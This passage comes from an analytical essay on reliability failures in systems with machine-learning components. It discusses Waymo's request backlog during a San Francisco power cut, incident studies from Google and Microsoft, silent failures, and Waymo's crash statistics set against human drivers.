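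Each part seems to have done what its designers intended. It makes sense for a car to ask for help when one traffic light fails. But the power cut made many cars ask at the same time, which can overwhelm the people who answer the requests. For example, if ten people can each answer one request per minute and 14 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front.

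Stopped cars can also create more work. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a research center for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this may be hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. The outage may therefore have slowed the answers while increasing the number of requests.

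Engineers know this problem from conventional software, where programs often resend requests that get no response. In a 2026 outage at the code-hosting company GitHub, a bug in a popular code editor made it repeat failed requests, and traffic to one service rose about tenfold, according to Surfing Complexity. A rule-based car that requested confirmation could have caused the same backlog as Waymo's cars.

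Whether a neural network contributed depends on why the cars requested checks. A trained model may have been uncertain about an unusual street scene, or a fixed rule may have triggered the requests. Waymo's explanation that the check helps a car make the safest choice fits both, so the incident is ambiguous. Letting every car proceed without a check would have prevented the backlog, but it would also have removed the check where it was needed. According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, Waymo has since begun an update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that a car no longer has to treat each dark traffic light as an isolated event.

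### Detection and diagnosis

The time needed to notice and explain these incidents varied enormously:

| Incident | Until people or tests noticed | Until an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | Immediately | 20 months (final NTSB report) |
| OpenAI's update | 2 days after full release | 7 days, still tentative |
| Anthropic's routing error | About 3 weeks, when the company began to investigate | At most 30 days |
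| Cloudflare's outage | 3 minutes | 2 hours 9 minutes |
| Waymo's backlog | The same day | 3 days |

These times don't all measure the same thing. The NTSB took 20 months partly because it also examined Uber's management and state regulation, but Uber had changed its software within about six months. The times also don't show that failures involving learned components generally take longer to explain. Ariane 5's investigators, who dealt only with conventional software, needed about six weeks.

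Cloudflare and Anthropic make a better comparison, because the faults in both cases were in ordinary code. Cloudflare's software produced obvious error messages, but its engineers first suspected an attack. The database update was gradual, so the query sometimes produced good files and sometimes bad ones, and the network kept recovering and failing again. By coincidence, the company's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also went down.

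Anthropic's servers mostly kept returning fluent answers. Users began to complain in early August, but the company couldn't easily distinguish these from the usual complaints. Its tests missed the problem partly because, in Anthropic's words, "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". This graceful degradation is normally an advantage, but here it helped to hide the fault. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

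At first, the routing error affected only 0.8 percent of requests to one model. Suppose users normally consider 5 percent of answers bad, and 15 percent of misrouted ones. The overall share of bad answers then rises from 5 to 5.08 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ with a standard statistical test, the company would need about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

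rated answers from before the fault and the same number from after it. Here n is about 1.2 million. On August 31, after an unrelated change to how the servers shared their work, the error affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour. At that level, the share of bad answers would be 6.6 percent, and about 3,300 ratings from each period would be enough.

If the component had a specification and one in ten misrouted requests produced a wrong result, about 5,750 test requests would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one wrong result, which would be enough to prove that something was broken. The routing error therefore supports the view that learned components make interactions harder to notice, but it is not evidence that the model caused this interaction.

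### What companies publish

Only the Tempe crash had an independent official investigation, and even there the NTSB relied on data that Uber supplied. For the other four incidents, most of the technical detail comes from the companies, and they decide which failures to explain and how fully. Anthropic, for example, writes that it doesn't usually share as much detail about its infrastructure as it did in this case.

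First accounts can also give a different impression from later ones. In *Anthropic status*, the programmer Willison (2025) quotes an early notice that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of requests to one model. The later report added that about 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had sent at least one message that went to the wrong kind of server. Both statements can be true because the first is about the share of requests and the second is about the share of users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation of its update "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as similar to a good report on an outage.

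SiliconANGLE's *Waymo's robotaxis lose their way as San Francisco traffic lights go blank* (2025) reported that the cars "simply shut down" at dark signals, which can't be true of all of them if Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is right. But that figure means little without the number of cars that got stuck and how long they waited. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reports that Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. That may well be correct, but it is also the explanation that most favors Waymo.

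Public reports often leave out the information most needed to judge interactive complexity. Surfing Complexity criticizes them because they tend to list repairs and include little about how engineers worked out what was happening. Without this, outsiders can't tell whether an interaction was hard to understand or people looked in the wrong place.

Companies can publish only the failures they notice, which probably leaves out many silent errors by learned components. But newspapers may give more attention to a stranded robotaxi than to an equally disruptive fault in a conventional ticketing system. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so counts of published incidents don't show how often unexpected interactions happen in either kind of system.

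## Failure counts from deployed systems

Companies record many more incidents internally than they describe in public. Engineers at Google and Microsoft have sorted such records by cause to find out which kinds of failure are common.

### Outages in a Google pipeline

Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. The pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, trains models on it and puts the models into use. For each outage, they asked whether machine learning was central to it and whether it arose because the pipeline is distributed across many computers. Most outages were not mainly about machine learning.

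*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (Huyen, 2022) reports that 60 of 96 outages over about 15 years had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as a scheduling program making a mistake or a program joining data from several sources incorrectly. The other 36, or 37.5 percent, were related to machine learning. *Demystifying ML in Production*, a 2021 talk by the Google engineer McGlohon, gives a lower share, with 30 percent "inherent to ML" and 40 percent "inherent to distributed systems". Thirty percent of 96 is about 29, so the two accounts differ by roughly seven outages, perhaps because "inherent" is a stricter test than "directly related".

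An outage can belong to both groups or to neither, so the 30 and 40 percent don't have to add up to 100. The share belonging to neither was 30 percent if the groups didn't overlap, and 60 percent if every machine-learning outage also belonged to the distributed group.

These categories don't separate unexpected interactions from other failures. McGlohon lists "unexpected / error-prone interactions between systems" alongside faulty rollouts and overload as usual causes that aren't specific to machine learning. An outage with a conventional cause can therefore be the kind of unexpected interaction Perrow described, and a model failure caused by poor training data may be an ordinary component failure. The count is good evidence that machine learning wasn't the main source of outages in this pipeline, but much weaker evidence about interactive complexity.

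Even telling the two kinds of cause apart is hard. Underwood (2021), in *Nothing to Recommend It*, tells a story based on a real outage but set in an invented online yarn shop. Customers complain about "weird" search results, and revenue falls. The engineers suspect the models that rank and recommend products, but find nothing wrong with them. Warm weather has shifted demand to lighter yarn, and the shop's best supplier of it has run out, so customers see odd substitutes.

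Underwood classifies this outage as not caused by machine learning. That seems fair, since a hand-written rule that showed the closest match in stock could have caused the same outage. But it is still an unexpected interaction between the weather, the supplier and the software, and a count based only on whether machine learning caused each outage would not show that.

### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

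Microsoft's records allow a comparison with other software. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services that run generative AI, mainly language models. They compared these with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. Company policy kept exact counts out of the paper, and it gives repair times in unspecified units:

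| Measure | Generative AI | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not automatic monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents they reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to restore service | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Incidents that engineers resolved with an improvised fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |

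Incidents in the AI services took about 1.7 times as long to resolve. (The paper also gives a ratio of 1.83, which doesn't match its averages.) Late detection doesn't fully explain this, because AI incidents took longer whether people or monitors reported them. They also took longer at every severity level and for every type of fix.

One reason is that the same symptom can have many causes. If a model returns gibberish, engineers may have to consider a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a bug and customer misuse. This supports the second reading of the claim, that learned components make interactions harder to understand. However, 45.9 percent of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. New conventional software might also have few suitable monitors and take longer to repair. Comparing AI services with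 other services of the same age would help separate the effects of newness from those of learned components, but Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Chen and colleagues sorted the causes of a smaller set of severe incidents into five groups: infrastructure (27.2 percent), configuration (24.5), code bugs (21.5), incorrect use by customers (14.1) and operator errors (12.7). None of the groups is for faults in the model itself, so the model's share is zero when incidents are counted by cause. But the main symptom in 14.5 percent of these incidents was invalid output, which includes poor answers and malfunctioning content filters, so the model's share could be as high as that if incidents are counted by symptom.

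The model may have contributed to some of the failures counted as customers' mistakes. When "wrong usage" leads to unexpected content, Microsoft's engineers may advise the customer to change the prompt. If a harmless rewording caused the problem, one could equally blame the model's sensitivity to wording.

Two smaller categories are closer to a count of interactions. Configuration updates, which can make one component incompatible with another, caused 6.4 percent of the severe incidents. Bugs that needed changes in several services caused another 6.3 percent, bringing the total to about one in eight. The paper gives no equivalent figure for other cloud services, so even this count doesn't show whether interactions are more common in systems that include a model.

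The people who assigned the causes reached almost perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.93) by labelling the incidents over several rounds, discussing their disagreements and keeping the round with the best agreement. The high kappa shows that they applied the same rules, but not that another team would have chosen the same categories.

A second Microsoft study shows how much the categories matter. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) analyzed 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025. They attributed 60 percent to the inference engine, the conventional program that loads and runs a model. Most of these were timeouts or shortages of resources such as memory. They attributed another 20 percent to infrastructure, 16 percent to model configuration and 4 percent to operations. If an incident had several causes, they counted only the one that appeared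 first in its summary. This rule is practical, but it would record only one of the interacting causes of a system accident.

Such a count can hide how a failure happened. In one of their cases, some requests took so long that the customer-facing program gave up and reported a timeout, although the program running the model later finished the work successfully. Each program behaved reasonably, but the customer got an error. The engineers reduced the problem by sending output as the model produced it, which kept the connection alive.

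Ranganathan and colleagues also report that 96 percent of the incidents affected only one endpoint, the address through which customers reach a model. This suggests that the company usually contained failures well, whatever caused them. Automatic monitors detected 74 percent of the incidents, compared with 61.7 percent in the earlier study. The difference may reflect the choice of incidents rather than better monitoring.

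*Beyond Microservices* (2026) summarizes a study of 929 bugs in five inference engines, the programs that run language models. Over 35 percent of the bugs caused problems other than crashes, such as wrong outputs or hangs. The paper also cites an analysis of two widely used programs, where about 40 percent of the bugs came from calling another program's functions incorrectly. Like the compiler error that affected Claude, these are faults in conventional code, not in anything a model learned.

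### Failures that leave no record

Outage records include only the failures that somebody noticed. Huyen gives the example of a translation program that people expect to return a translation within, say, a second and to be accurate 99 percent of the time. If no translation arrives, the user sees an error and a monitor can raise an alarm, but users who don't know the other language may not notice when too many translations are wrong. Huyen therefore says that machine-learning systems often fail "silently". Underwood similarly says that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often the first to detect a problem.

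This can distort each component's share of the recorded faults. Suppose ordinary code and a learned component each cause 100 serious faults a year, and engineers notice 90 of the faults in the code but only 30 of those in the learned component. The company then records 120 faults and attributes a quarter of them to the learned component, although that component caused half of the 200 that occurred. Conventional rules can fail silently too, like the insurer's rule that read "1.200" as €1.20, but nobody knows how often either kind of fault goes unnoticed.

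A count also needs a denominator, such as the number of requests, claims or miles. Chen and colleagues report that AI incidents at Microsoft rose nearly tenfold from the period of GPT-4's predecessor to the period after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, but the number of users also grew enormously. The incident rate would have roughly halved if use had grown twentyfold, and roughly doubled if use had grown fivefold.

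### Crashes per mile

Failure counts for driverless taxis suffer less from both problems than counts for most systems, because an injury or an inflated airbag is hard to miss and the operator knows how far its cars have driven. Waymo publishes the most extensive figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The cars rely heavily on neural networks, so their record tests whether a system with learned components can be predictable.

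| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99) |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on Waymo's counts, which assumes that crashes are independent and treats the human figures as exact.

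The human figures come from police reports and traffic data for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them because crash rates vary within a city and its cars drive more in some parts than in others. It also raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The airbag figure has no such correction and still shows a reduction of 82 percent.

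Low crash rates aren't the same as predictable ones, but successive editions of the data allow a rough test of prediction. By the end of March 2026, Waymo had recorded 156 injury crashes and 66 airbag crashes in 220.6 million miles. At those rates, the next 50.7 million miles should have brought about 36 injury crashes and 15 airbag crashes. The actual increases were 27 and 14. Chance alone would usually produce between 24 and 48 injury crashes and between 8 and 23 airbag crashes, so both results were within the expected range. (Later corrections to the records could shift these numbers slightly.)

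This is the best field evidence that a system with learned components can be predictable in aggregate. It doesn't let us predict individual crashes, though, and the reduction varied widely by crash type. Compared with the human benchmark, Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The calculation also assumes that crashes happen independently. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, whereas many of Waymo's cars may run the same software. The fleet drives about 3.9 million miles a week and would normally have between two and three injury crashes in that time. If a faulty update made such crashes ten times as likely, there would be about 26. Past crash rates can't rule out this kind of common-mode failure, and Waymo's totals combine many software versions. The company evaluates new versions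 with separate tests before releasing them.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US car insurers, supports Waymo's general conclusion but gives a less favourable estimate. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, the crash rate was 4 percent higher than for people, although the sample was relatively small.

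The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They counted any crash in which an airbag inflated, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies, 22 percent met their standard. Different rules would have changed the result, as they would in the outage studies.

IIHS also criticizes the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not miles. Its data include 89 reportable crashes by Waymo, 50 by Cruise (another robotaxi company), and 10 by Zoox. Without the other companies' mileage, nobody can tell from these numbers whether their cars crash more often than Waymo's.

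Waymo's comparison has other limits. It leaves out freeways, and the cars haven't driven far enough to support a separate claim about deaths. The figures also describe the whole service, including its remote staff, rather than the networks alone. Some unexpected interactions barely affect crash rates. The backlog of requests during the San Francisco power cut blocked traffic, but the stopped cars would add to a crash count only if something hit them.

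More importantly, the benchmark for Waymo's figures is human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the figures don't show how a car controlled entirely by hand-written rules would have done. No company runs a taxi service with such cars at a comparable scale.

### Added or displaced failures

The share of failures attributed to machine learning doesn't show whether machine learning increased the total. Suppose a system with a learned component has 100 outages, and engineers attribute 30 of them to machine learning. Let M be those 30 outages. Let I be the outages with a conventional label that would not have happened without the learned component, and R the outages that hand-written rules would have caused in its place. The switch from rules to learning then changes the total by

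M + I − R

The same 30 percent share is compatible with very different results:

| I | R | Total with rules | Total with learning | Effect of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 43% more outages |
| 0 | 30 | 100 | 100 | No change |
| 0 | 60 | 130 | 100 | 23% fewer outages |
| 20 | 30 | 80 | 100 | 25% more outages |

In the first row, all the machine-learning outages are additional. In the second, they replace an equal number of outages that faulty rules would have caused. The last row allows for indirect effects. Huyen notes that machine learning needs more computing power, so it may make servers crash more often, even if the crashes look ordinary.

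*Reliable Machine Learning*, an O'Reilly book that Underwood co-wrote, says that training pipelines have all the problems of other data pipelines "plus a few ML-specific ones". This suggests added risk, but only compared with a data pipeline that does no training. The insurer would have to compare its network with the rules that would otherwise read the claims.

Machine learning's share of failures can also change while the number of machine-learning failures stays the same. Huyen expects the share to rise as companies get better tools for the conventional parts. If such tools cut the other 70 outages to 35, the share would rise from 30 to 46 percent, although the system would have become more reliable.

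Measuring R would require running two versions of a system on the same work, one with rules and one with a learned component, and checking both for silent errors. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison of deployed systems. One obstacle is that failures are rare. Suppose unplanned interactions cause wrong payments on 5 of every 10,000 forms with rules and 10 of every 10,000 with a network. The insurer would need about 47,000 forms for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, and someone would have to check every payment. At 10,000 forms a year, processing both sets would take more than nine years, but a company that handles a million a year could finish in about five weeks.
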